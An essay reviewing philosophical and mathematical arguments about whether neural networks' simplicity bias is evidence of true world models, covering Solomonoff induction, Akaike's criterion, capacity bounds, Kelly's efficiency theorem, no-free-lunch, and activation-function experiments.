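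The weights in this formula don't have to favor simplicity, though. We could choose one enormous network with random parameters in advance and give it a weight of ½. Its true error would almost certainly be within 0.7 points of its training error, but that guarantee is useless because a random network gets about 90% of the images wrong. A useful bound requires a function that has a high weight and also fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that compression bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible. Lotfi and colleagues have to appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets to explain why these networks are compressible.

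The bound shows that a highly compressible network that fits its training data will predict well on more data from the same source, but not why such a network exists. It also concerns only the error rate, so a compact network that relied on a shortcut would get the same guarantee as one with a true world model.

### The universal prior

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict any sequence of data that a computer could generate. His universal prior covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. We can define it by feeding random bits to a universal computer. A particular program of *L* bits has probability 2^(−*L*), and the prior probability of a sequence is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with it. To predict the next bit, we compare the probabilities of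 the sequence's two possible continuations.

The usual measure of success is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of ½, 2 bits for ¼, and zero if the predictor was certain of the correct bit.

Suppose a hypothesis has weight *w* in the universal prior and gives the observed sequence a probability of *p*. The universal prior's probability for the sequence is a sum over all the hypotheses, and one term is *w* × *p*, so the sum is at least *w* × *p*. Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the universal prior's total loss is at most the hypothesis's own loss, −log₂*p*, plus −log₂*w*. This bound holds for every hypothesis and every sequence, however long.

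For example, if a hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the combined predictor loses at most 20 bits more in total than that hypothesis does. Suppose the hypothesis predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, and all the remaining weight is on the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. After 10 bits, the combined predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of 50.05%. After 20 bits the probability is 75%, and after 30 bits it is 99.95%. By then the predictor has lost 19.999 of the possible 20 bits. Over a million predictions, the loss averages 0.00002 bits each.

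If the data come from a computable process, the predictions also converge to the true probabilities, but the predictor may not identify the true process. Two programs that always make the same predictions keep the same relative weights, because no observation can favor one over the other. If one is 10 bits shorter, it starts out 1,024 times as probable and stays that way. The data therefore never test the assumption that the shorter program is more likely to describe the real mechanism.

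### Any weighting has the same guarantee

The proof of the loss bound does not depend on shorter programs having more weight. Someone who prefers complexity could give a particular million-bit program a weight of 2^(−20) and a particular 10-bit program a weight of 2^(−1,000). The same proof would then limit the extra loss to 20 bits for the complex hypothesis and 1,000 bits for the simple one. *Solomonoff induction* concludes that the universal prior is reliable because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. Even a weighting that favors some very complex hypotheses can count as a universal prior, given a suitable choice of computer.

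Defenders can reply that no prior can favor more complex hypotheses indefinitely. A prior's weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 2²⁰ hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−20) or higher. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length, so the weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer. But the decline can begin at any length. A prior could spread most of its weight over programs a million bits long, with the decline starting only after that, and it would favor complex hypotheses in every situation anyone is likely to meet.

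The guarantee also doesn't carry over to real networks, because the universal prior isn't computable and networks are. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs a bit that the predictor gave a probability of ½ or less. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, on a sequence that a computer can easily generate.

Wan and Mei (2025) nevertheless argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates the universal prior. They treat the trained model as part of a program that reproduces a text, so a better model gives a shorter program. But their proof counts the model's weights as part of the computer, so the weights don't add to the program's length. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, this leaves out 112 billion bits. *Solomonoff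 induction* points out that any computable prediction method can count as an approximation of the universal prior if the computer can be chosen freely. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are closer to the universal prior than other predictors are.

### Explaining success by a simple world

Without a theorem that favors simplicity, the case depends on the world being simple. The success of neural networks could be evidence that it is, since networks with a simplicity bias have done well on images, speech, text and many other kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but they object to then using the world's simplicity to explain that success. If we believe the world is simple only because networks succeed, then saying that they succeed because the world is simple adds no information about why they succeed.

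The best reply is to find evidence of simplicity outside machine learning, such as locality and symmetry in physics, or the fact that ordinary file compression works on most of the data that people store. This evidence avoids the circularity, but it supports a narrower claim about fundamental laws and particular datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that some of the simplicity may come from people, who decide what to measure, how to classify it and which records to keep. A tidy dataset might then reflect good curation as much as a simple world, although this is less plausible for the huge collections of ordinary text that language models learn from.

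Chen would reply that the demand for further justification has to stop somewhere. Science depends on induction, and Hume showed that every attempt to justify induction is either inadequate or circular, so we have to adopt some basic principle. Chen finds the usual candidate, that nature is uniform, either empty or too strict. Suppose force equals mass times acceleration until midnight, and after that equals acceleration times a long polynomial in the mass. A single formula that mentions midnight describes both periods, so in one sense even this law is uniform. If we ban laws that mention particular times, we rule out serious proposals in cosmology about the beginning of the universe. By preferring simple laws, we can reject the midnight law without ruling out those proposals.

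This is a good argument that scientists may reasonably expect simple laws. It is weaker as an explanation of why neural networks succeed, because a principle we adopt out of necessity could still be false, and a simplicity bias can work only if the world is actually simple. Chen's principle is also about fundamental laws, while most of what networks learn, such as which photographs show dogs, is not a law of nature.

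Defenders can fairly point out that their opponents make unproved assumptions too. The standard guarantees in machine learning, including the compression bounds, assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. But the source could have any level of complexity, so someone can accept the assumption without believing that the world is simple.

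## The case that simplicity helps prediction without indicating truth

A simple model can predict better than a complex one even when the simple model is false and the complex one is true. This is because the complex model has more parameters to estimate, and estimates from limited data always contain some error.

Suppose a quantity has a true average of 0.1, and each measurement of it includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One model fixes the average at 0, which is false. Another estimates the average from the measurements. The false model is off by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01. The estimate from *n* measurements has an average squared error of 1/*n*, which is 0.04 with 25 measurements. With fewer than 100 measurements, the false model has the lower average squared error.

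### Akaike's criterion

Someone who doesn't know the true average can't do this calculation. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate from the data alone which model will predict better. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, Forster and Sober (1994) used his result to argue that data can help guide the choice of what form a curve should take. Philosophers had mostly thought that data can't settle this, so the choice must depend on simplicity, prior probabilities or background theory. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls Forster and Sober's point "quite a revelation" for philosophers of science, who had usually thought that judging simplicity takes deep insight rather than a formula.

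A model in this sense is a family of functions with adjustable parameters. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, and a higher value means a closer fit. Akaike's criterion subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood and favors the model with the highest score.

The subtraction corrects for fitting noise. In the standard case, fitting one parameter raises the log-likelihood of the training data by half a point on average, compared with using the parameter's true value, because the fitted value partly follows the noise. New data have different noise, so the same fitted value lowers their log-likelihood by half a point on average. The training log-likelihood therefore overstates the log-likelihood to expect on new data by about one point per parameter.

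Suppose 100 measurements depend on five parameters. The true model estimates all five, while a false model sets three of them to zero.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | −101.5 | 2 | −103.5 |
| True | −100 | 5 | −105 |

The true model fits better by 1.5 points, but adding three useless parameters would improve the fit by that much on average, so the better fit is no evidence that the extra parameters are worth estimating. By Akaike's estimate, the false model will do 1.5 points better on a new dataset of the same size, which means it will assign the new data about 4.5 times the probability that the true model does.

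The three missing effects are real, so leaving them out must lose some accuracy. If they are weak, the loss might be 0.01 points per measurement, or 1 point over 100 new measurements. Estimating three extra parameters loses 1.5 points, so the false model still predicts better, though by less than the scores implied. With 1,000 measurements, leaving the effects out loses 10 points and estimating them still loses 1.5, so the true model predicts much better.

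Kelly (2005) points out in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* that this reason for preferring the simpler model would remain even if God told us which model was true. We would still have to estimate the true model's parameters, and with little data the simpler, false model would predict better. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model is true.

Even with plenty of data, the criterion does not reliably find the true model. It keeps a parameter whose true value is zero whenever including that parameter improves the fit by more than one point, which happens about 16% of the time, however many measurements there are. With two such parameters, it correctly drops both only about 71% of the time. This hardly affects predictions, because the estimates of the unnecessary parameters approach zero as the data grow.

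The accuracy that Akaike's criterion estimates is also limited to data from the same source. Kelly notes that a model that predicts such data well may be badly wrong about the effects of a new policy. For example, the number of medicines in a person's cupboard may predict illness well, but emptying the cupboard would not cure the illness.

### Capacity and the size of the error

Statistical learning theory offers a more general argument of the same kind, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) sets out for problems with yes-or-no answers. A learner picks a function from a class of functions. The theory puts an upper limit on the gap between the function's training error and its true error, which is its error rate on new data from the same source. This limit depends on the capacity of the class.

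One measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of predicting whether a mango is good from its color and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and each rule in the class draws a straight line across the square and labels the mangoes on one side good. Three mangoes can be labeled good or bad in 2³ = 8 ways, and if they aren't in a row, some line produces each labeling. No four mangoes allow this. For example, if four mangoes sit at the corners of the square and only two opposite ones are good, no line separates the good from the bad. The VC dimension of the class is therefore 3.

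If the VC dimension is finite, enough examples will make it very likely that every function in the class has a training error close to its true error. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and halving the gap between the two errors takes about four times as many examples.

The calculation is easiest for a class with a finite number of functions, *N*. The error bound for individual networks in the previous section applies if each function gets the same weight, 1/*N*. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, it gives these limits:

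| Functions in the class | Most that the true error can exceed the training error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 percentage points |
| 1 million | 9.6 points |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 34.3 points |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | No guarantee (over 100 points) |

Only the number of functions matters here. Sterkenburg credits Judea Pearl with noticing in 1978 that any class with the same number of functions would give the same result, even if all of them are very complex. A class that looks simple can also have unlimited capacity. The curves sin(*ax*) have one adjustable parameter, *a*, but with a large enough *a* they can separate suitably placed points in any way.

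The argument holds for every possible source of data, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple. It also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The true error of the chosen function is the error of the best function in the class plus the extra error from not finding that best function. Low capacity limits only the second part. If the good mangoes are the ones of medium color and medium softness, even the best line might be wrong about 30% of the time. With enough examples, a learner restricted to lines will then have a true error of about 30% and a training error close to that, so the training error shows how poor its predictions will be.

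Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants such a guarantee should express their prior beliefs about the problem as a class of low capacity. How small the class can be depends on those beliefs, since a class that leaves out every good function is useless. A learner can also divide a large class into smaller ones and accept a worse fit in exchange for lower capacity, much as Akaike's criterion trades fit against the number of parameters. Norton and others think that such methods depend on the assumption that simpler models are more likely to be accurate in the domain. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the mathematics does not depend on that assumption. They are right about the guarantee itself, but a learner who hopes for a low true error still has to assume that the class contains a good function.

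### Using a theory without believing it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated simplicity as a practical virtue, which gives us a reason to use a theory or work on it but no reason to think it true. He thought it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated, unless one has metaphysical or theological grounds for thinking so.

This fits his constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes this as the view that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. A scientist can accept a theory as empirically adequate without believing what it implies about things nobody can observe.

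Chen thinks that simplicity justifies physicists in believing in the electromagnetic field, even though a theory without the field predicts the same motions. On van Fraassen's view, physicists are justified in using the simpler theory because it is easier to work with, and they can leave open whether the field exists. The same attitude makes sense for two networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. The simpler network may be more convenient to study, but that doesn't make its representations of the world more accurate.

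Van Fraassen's view is less helpful when theories differ in their predictions. A law of gravity that changes tomorrow fits every observation so far, and the convenience of a simpler law is no reason to expect the changing one to fail. Van Fraassen does not think we have to justify that expectation. As Sterkenburg explains, he rejects defending our beliefs from the ground up and asks how to improve the ones we already have. That may be reasonable for scientists, but it doesn't explain why neural networks succeed. A network has to give some answer for every new input, and a simplicity bias affects how often the answer is right.

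### The fewest changes of mind

Kelly agrees that simplicity doesn't indicate the truth. The rule of always choosing the simplest theory is the same whatever the truth is, so it is no more informative than a broken thermometer. But Kelly (2007) argues in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* that following the rule is still the most efficient way to reach the truth.

One of his examples is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Nobody knows how many it will emit or when the last will come, and the task is to work out the total. A scientist who follows Occam's razor eventually answers with the number seen so far.

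Suppose two particles have appeared, and a less patient scientist guesses that the total is three. If no third particle appears, this scientist must eventually go back to two, or the answer will stay wrong forever. A third particle may still appear after that, and the answer must then change again. The table shows the number of changes of mind from the guess onward, for a scientist who follows Occam's razor after first going back to two.

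| Total number of particles | Following Occam's razor throughout | Guessing three first, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

The guess adds one change of mind in every row. It can help if the third particle comes early, so Occam's razor has an advantage only in the worst case.

Many scientific questions have a similar structure. If a law is a polynomial, each power of *x* with a nonzero coefficient is what Kelly calls an effect. An effect that exists may appear in the data arbitrarily late, but one that doesn't exist never appears. For example, a line with a tiny slope looks flat until someone measures it precisely enough.

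Kelly compares strategies by how many false answers they give, how many answers they retract, and how long they take to retract them. He considers the worst case separately for each number of effects still to come. Among the strategies that eventually reach the truth, the efficient ones either choose the simplest theory compatible with the data or suspend judgment. Once they choose a theory, they keep it for as long as it remains the simplest. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extend the result to strategies that make random choices.

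Kelly acknowledges that the argument depends on considering the worst case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no particle ever appears, a 60% chance that one appears soon, and a 10% chance that the first appears late. Someone who starts with "none", as Occam's razor recommends, changes their mind 0.7 times on average. Someone who starts with "at least one", and switches to "none" if nothing appears soon, changes their mind only 0.5 times on average. Occam's razor does better on average only if the chance of an early particle is below 50%, and assuming this in general amounts to assuming that the truth tends to be simple.

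Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, raises what is probably the main objection to Kelly's argument, which is that it concerns reaching the truth in the long run and gives no reason to trust the simplest theory's next prediction. After we have detected two particles, Occam's razor leads to the answer "two", which implies that there won't be a third tomorrow. Kelly has shown that giving this answer is an efficient way to reach the truth, but not that a third particle is unlikely. Similarly, passengers board a plane because they expect the accepted theory of aerodynamics to hold tomorrow. A theory on which planes start falling out of the sky tomorrow fits the same data. If simplicity is our only reason for rejecting that theory, a justification for simplicity ought to give us some confidence that the plane will stay up.

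Fitzpatrick considers the reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so efficiency is the best we can hope for. Fitzpatrick objects that an account of scientific method that gives no confidence in any prediction leaves out much of what people use science for. This objection seems right, but Kelly's theorem still gives a reason to start simple when there will be time to correct mistakes.

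Kelly's strategy somewhat resembles the training of neural networks, which often learn simple patterns before complex ones. But a network usually becomes more complex through further training on the same data, while Kelly's scientist changes theories because new effects have appeared. Once training stops, the network normally keeps its function, and people rely on its next answer. Kelly's argument doesn't support that answer, nor does it give a reason to choose between two networks that compute the same function with different internals, since future data could never favor one over the other.

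### Networks that fit random labels

The capacity argument does bear on predicting the next answer, but it doesn't apply to many successful neural networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary image classifiers on randomly labeled pictures. The networks fit these labels almost perfectly, even though random labels couldn't help them predict the labels of new pictures. When trained on the real labels, the same kinds of network labeled new pictures well.

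With random labels from ten equally common classes, any function is wrong on about 90% of new pictures, so a network with no training errors has a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error. A capacity bound has to hold for every source of data, including random labels. If the class of functions that training can reach were small enough to guarantee a gap of, say, 5 points, a gap of 90 would almost never occur. No such guarantee exists for these networks, so it can't explain why the gap is small when the labels are real.

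The other classical explanation is that training sacrifices some fit for simplicity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this by switching off three common techniques meant to do this, including a penalty on large weights. The networks did slightly worse on new pictures but still predicted their labels well.

Noisy data make the difficulty especially clear. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. No function can then have a true error below 10%, but a network that interpolates (fits the training data perfectly, noise included) has a training error of zero. The gap between the two errors is at least 10 points however many examples there are, so no upper bound on it can shrink toward zero.

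Fitting noise can still be harmless. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, who split an interpolating function into a simple part and a spiky part. An example is a smooth curve with a very narrow spike at each noisy training point. The spikes let the function fit the noise, but a new input rarely lands on one, so the smooth curve determines nearly all the predictions.

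Larger networks may also do better than smaller ones. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues increased the capacity of several kinds of learner and measured their errors on new data. The error first fell and then rose, as classical theory would suggest, and was high where the learner could only just fit the training data. With more capacity, it fell again. A common explanation is that a larger class of functions contains more that fit the training data perfectly, including some smoother than any perfect fit in the smaller class, so a learner that prefers smooth functions benefits from the extra capacity.

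### From simple classes to simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling this explanation an application of Occam's razor. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem connects low capacity to a small gap. In the new explanations, the class is extremely complex, and simplicity is a property of the individual function that training selects. The researchers know of no comparable theorem for this second kind of simplicity. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about which functions are good look like a familiar rule of method.

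They consider two kinds of result that might seem to fill the gap. Some error bounds use the size of a trained network's weights. Their proofs treat the network as a member of the class of all networks with weights that small, so the bounds are still about classes, and they usually guarantee nothing for networks that interpolate. Compression bounds apply to individual networks, but they are useful only when a compressible network can fit the data.

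No theorem could show that simple functions predict well without some assumption about the data. In the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues, for example, 64 training patterns don't determine the answers to the other 64. If the simplest function that fits the training data is right about all of those 64, reversing their true answers would make it wrong about every one without changing the training data. A theorem that applied equally to both cases couldn't favor the simple function. The classical theorem avoids this problem because it limits only the gap between training error and error on new data, both of which can be high.

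### How much this weakens the inference to truth

The inference from simplicity to true world models assumes that simple functions predict new data better than other functions that fit. In the Boolean experiments, networks with a stronger simplicity bias did predict better when the target was simple, and this result doesn't depend on a general theorem. The argument of Sterkenburg and colleagues removes a general reason to expect the same on the next task, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. Someone who relies on the assumption therefore needs evidence about the data in question.

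Even a suitable theorem wouldn't show that a simpler model is more likely to be true. Akaike's criterion can correctly favor a model that everyone knows to be false, and a capacity bound applies equally to a class in which every function is false. Both concern only errors on data from the same source, not a network's internal states.

The lack of a theorem is also a problem for the view that simplicity helps prediction without indicating truth. That view was attractive because it seemed to need no assumption about how simple the world is. But for networks that interpolate, some assumption about the data is necessary, and the obvious one is that the true function is simple.

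A preference for simple solutions can improve predictions even when the simple solution is false. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The training data show that the first weight is 3, but the second input was always 0, so nothing is known about its weight. The solution with the smallest weights sets it to 0. If the true value is equally likely to be 2 or −2, this solution is certainly false, but when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, its squared error is always 4. Guessing 2 gives a squared error of either 0 or 16, which averages 8. Zero gives the lowest average squared error of any guess because it is the mean of the two possible values.

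This kind of caution can explain why a simple function predicts better than the alternatives, but not why it would predict well. An average squared error of 4 is still large. Many neural networks correctly classify more than 90% of new images from the same source, and avoiding extreme guesses wouldn't be enough to achieve that. Their high accuracy is good evidence that the functions they learn are close to the right ones for those data, but much weaker evidence about how they compute their answers.

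## The case that it depends on the domain and the description language

Networks that fit their data perfectly seem to succeed only when the true function is simple, but it doesn't have to be simple in every domain. On the conditional view, simplicity is evidence of truth only if some fact about the domain makes it so and the description language used to measure simplicity suits that domain.

### Facts that make simplicity evidence

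Elliott Sober, who helped bring Akaike's criterion into philosophy, argues in *Ockham's Razors* (2015) that no general principle makes simpler theories more likely to be true, and that whether parsimony counts as evidence depends on background facts. One of his main examples is a method biologists use to work out how species are related. They choose the family tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes to explain the species' traits.

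Suppose species A and B are close relatives, and so are C and D. The true tree has a branch to each species and a fifth branch connecting the two pairs. If A and B share one version of a trait while C and D share another, the trait favors the true tree, which needs only one change to explain it while other trees need two. A trait favors a wrong tree if A and C share one version while B and D share another. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that more traits can favor the wrong tree than the true one if some species evolve much faster than others. In the table, every trait has a 10% chance of changing along each branch, except where the first column gives a higher chance.

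| Chance of change on the branches to A and C | Traits favoring the true tree | Traits favoring A with C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 per 1,000 | 16 per 1,000 |
| 40% | 68 per 1,000 | 124 per 1,000 |

In the first row, the simplest tree is very likely to be the true one if biologists examine enough traits. In the second, A and C change so often that many of their traits match by coincidence, and examining more traits makes the simplest tree more likely to be wrong. The method and its measure of simplicity are the same in both rows, so biologists need to know something about rates of evolution before they can treat a tree's simplicity as evidence that it is true.

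Norton goes further in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), arguing that facts about the subject justify all inductive reasoning. If one sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, we can conclude that other samples will too, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element usually melt at the same temperature. If one sample of wax melts at 91°C, an inference of the same form about other waxes is unjustified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

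Norton thinks appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the domain. Oceanographers predict tides by adding up regular waves, and the two largest usually have periods of about 12.4 and 12 hours. This description is simple, but they trust it because they know that the Moon and the Sun cause the tides. If the same two waves happened to fit a week of share prices, nobody should expect them to fit the next week.

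Norton accepts the objection that we know such facts only through earlier inductive reasoning, but he thinks that facts from different subjects can support one another without relying on a universal principle. Whether or not that works for science, a network usually has no such facts available. Its bias comes from its design, so the bias will suit the subject only if the designers chose well or were lucky.

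### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) is often cited as proof that no bias is better than any other. Wolpert proved that every learner makes the same number of errors on inputs it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. For example, with two unseen inputs and yes-or-no answers, there are four possible pairs of answers. Any guess gets both answers right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the fourth. A learner that prefers simple functions therefore does no better on average than one that prefers complex functions.

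The equal weighting is a strong assumption, because it makes the unseen answers independent coin flips, which no one could learn to predict. Mingard and colleagues had networks predict 64 unseen answers in their Boolean experiments. If those answers had been coin flips, a learner would have got 58 or more right (just over 90%) about once in 220 billion attempts. Networks often exceed 90% on real tasks, so real tasks are not a random sample of all possible functions. The theorem shows that a bias can succeed only if it suits the task, but not how often that happens.

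The theorem also doesn't rule out general guarantees. Here Sterkenburg and colleagues draw on *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, a 2021 article by Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald. Many learning algorithms take a class of functions as an input, and the capacity guarantees described earlier hold for any class of low enough capacity. The theorem means only that no single class contains a good function for every task, so the choice of class has to depend on the subject.

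Teney and colleagues cite a result from Kolmogorov complexity theory that target functions must lean toward low complexity. They point out that this makes simplicity a good bias on average, though it can still be a poor one for a particular task.

### Green and grue

Even within one subject, people can disagree about which hypothesis is simplest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with the invented word "grue." A thing is grue if we have already observed it and it is green, or if we have not yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the next one will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue.

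Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions observation. But suppose a community grows up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if already observed and green if not. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say that it means grue if already observed and bleen if not.

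*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example with computer programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. In a language with a built-in command for the second sequence, the program for that sequence could be shorter. A predictor that prefers short programs in that language would then predict a one after ten zeros.

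"Green" seems to be the better word because an emerald's color depends on how its material absorbs light, not on whether anyone has looked at it. But that reason is a fact about emeralds and light, so anyone who uses it to defend ordinary language has accepted the conditional view.

### How much the choice of computer matters

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal computer in the same way, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first receives a translation program, so switching computers lengthens the shortest program for any object by at most the length of the translator. That length is a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

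The constant that limits how much a hypothesis's length can change between computers may still be large compared with the differences between hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis A takes 5,000 bits to write on one computer and hypothesis B takes 5,050, including a 1,000-bit routine that A doesn't use. A second computer is identical except that it has this routine built in. On the second computer, B takes only about 4,050 bits while A still takes 5,000, so B is now the simpler hypothesis.

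| | First computer | Second computer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of A | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Length of B | 5,050 bits | 4,050 bits |
| Favored hypothesis | A, by a factor of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) | B, by a factor of 2⁹⁵⁰ (about 10²⁸⁶) |

The invariance theorem holds for both computers with a constant of about 1,000 bits. That would be tiny compared with a sequence of a billion bits, but it is 20 times the difference between the lengths of A and B, and their relative probability depends on that difference.

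Enough evidence can overcome a bad choice of computer. Each observation that is twice as probable under A as under B adds one bit in A's favor, so 950 of them would cancel B's 950-bit advantage. But if both hypotheses fit all the data equally well, which one is favored depends on the choice of computer. Networks that fit their training data perfectly are in this position, because many other functions fit the same data.

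*Solomonoff induction* points out that if we choose the computer after seeing a sequence, the sequence's complexity can change by any amount. We can design a computer on which the one-bit program "0" prints that sequence, while "1" followed by any program runs that program as the original computer would. The chosen sequence then has a complexity of one bit, and every other sequence is at most one bit more complex than before. To rule out this computer as rigged, we need a standard for what counts as a natural computer, and the invariance theorem doesn't provide one.

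### Putnam's argument and Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, also reply that the choice of computer used to define it matters less as the data grow. Versions based on different computers all give some weight to every computable hypothesis, so their predictions almost certainly converge. Nobody can compute these priors, but defenders reply that we can approximate them, for example by limiting how long we search for short programs.

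Neth uses a proof that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to argue that these two replies conflict. Putnam, who was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, showed that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. His proof uses the construction described earlier, in which each new bit is one that the method gave a probability of 50% or less.

For example, after *n* bits, *k* of which were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession assigns a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next bit being 1. Putnam's construction can be applied to this rule, choosing 0 whenever the two bits are equally probable.

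| Bits so far | Probability of a one | Next bit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is 01010…, one of the simplest patterns, and Laplace's rule never learns it. A second predictor could start with half its weight on this pattern and half on Laplace's rule. After ten bits of the pattern, it gives the correct next bit a probability of 99.98%, while Laplace's rule still gives it 50%. Laplace's rule always gives zero probability to the alternation continuing forever, while the second predictor's probability for this approaches 100%, so the gap between them grows with more data. The second predictor will also fail on some other computable sequence, which we can build in the same way.

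Defenders of the universal prior face a dilemma. If they use the exact prior, the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate, but no person or machine can calculate its predictions. If they use computable approximations, the predictions of two reasonable approximations may never converge. They could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but some of those sequences would be computable, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions about the world.

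The argument shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not how often approximations would disagree about real data. It is still a strong objection to the idea that one standard of simplicity suits every subject. Even guaranteed convergence would help only in the long run and, as Neth notes, would give us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

### A network's design as its language

A network's design affects which functions it can compute easily. The same function may need only a few units and small weights in one design but many units or large weights in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that anyone who explains a network's success by its preference for small weights must also explain why small weights are a good sign in that design.

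The encoding of the inputs matters too. If a network receives ten bits *x*₁, …, *x*₁₀ as +1s and −1s, their parity has degree 10, while the function that copies *x*₅ has degree 1. If it instead receives the running products *z*₁ = *x*₁, *z*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂, and so on up to *z*₁₀ = *x*₁*x*₂…*x*₁₀, it has the same information, but parity is now just *z*₁₀, with degree 1, and copying *x*₅ requires *z*₄*z*₅, with degree 2. Neither encoding is simpler in itself, as with green and grue, but parity would be hard for a network biased toward low degree to learn with the first encoding and easy with the second.

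*Solomonoff induction* draws a similar lesson from the results of Mingard and colleagues, which identify one particular bias. We still need to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

### Tasks that suit the usual bias and tasks that don't

Teney and colleagues tested this by changing the description language. Their 2024 work had traced the usual simplicity bias largely to the ReLU activation function, so in 2025 they used a computer search to find better ones. Each candidate was a line through about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. The search repeatedly trained a new network with the current activation function, then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. It did not use simplicity as a criterion, and the researchers measured simplicity only afterward.

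For image classification, where the new functions brought almost no improvement, a search that started from ReLU found a smoother version very similar to the already popular GeLU. A search that started from a flat line found quite different, wave-like functions that worked about as well.

The new functions did help in the regression tasks, which used the same images and correct labels. Instead of choosing among ten classes, the network had to output the class number itself, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, and the researchers rounded its answer to the nearest class. Greater complexity went with greater accuracy in regression but not in classification, so the best level of simplicity depended on how the answers were encoded.

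Neural networks have often done worse than decision trees on tables of data, such as records of house prices or loans. A small change in one column can make a large difference, as when electricity use drops sharply from Friday to Saturday. Across 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, and new activation functions closed the gap. Using a separate activation function for each column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. On some datasets, though, the best networks were fairly simple and ReLU did well.

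The largest differences came from 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 27, where counting returns to 0 after 26. A single activation function optimized for all the tasks scored 61.5% on average, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. For modular addition, the search found functions that look like sine waves, which makes sense because both repeat.

These results are good evidence that a preference for smooth functions isn't always best, but weaker evidence against a preference for simplicity in general. Modular addition is complex by the researchers' measure because its output keeps jumping, yet it has a very short description in ordinary mathematics. Defenders of simplicity can say that the search found a language in which the true function is simple. But the search needed examples from the tasks to find that language, and someone with only ReLU and a general preference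 for simplicity would not have known to look for it.

The experiments also used small, basic networks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of larger models that match images with text. They strengthened the simplicity bias by smoothing the activation functions, then trained the models further on particular tasks. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from a different source than their training images, while more complex models did better on images subtly altered to fool them. So the best strength of the bias can differ even among image tasks.

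The measure of simplicity mattered here too. In one CLIP model, smoothing raised the ratio of sensitivity to coarse patterns over sensitivity to fine detail from 1.59 to 2.42. But the measure Teney and colleagues had used, adapted to CLIP, barely changed.

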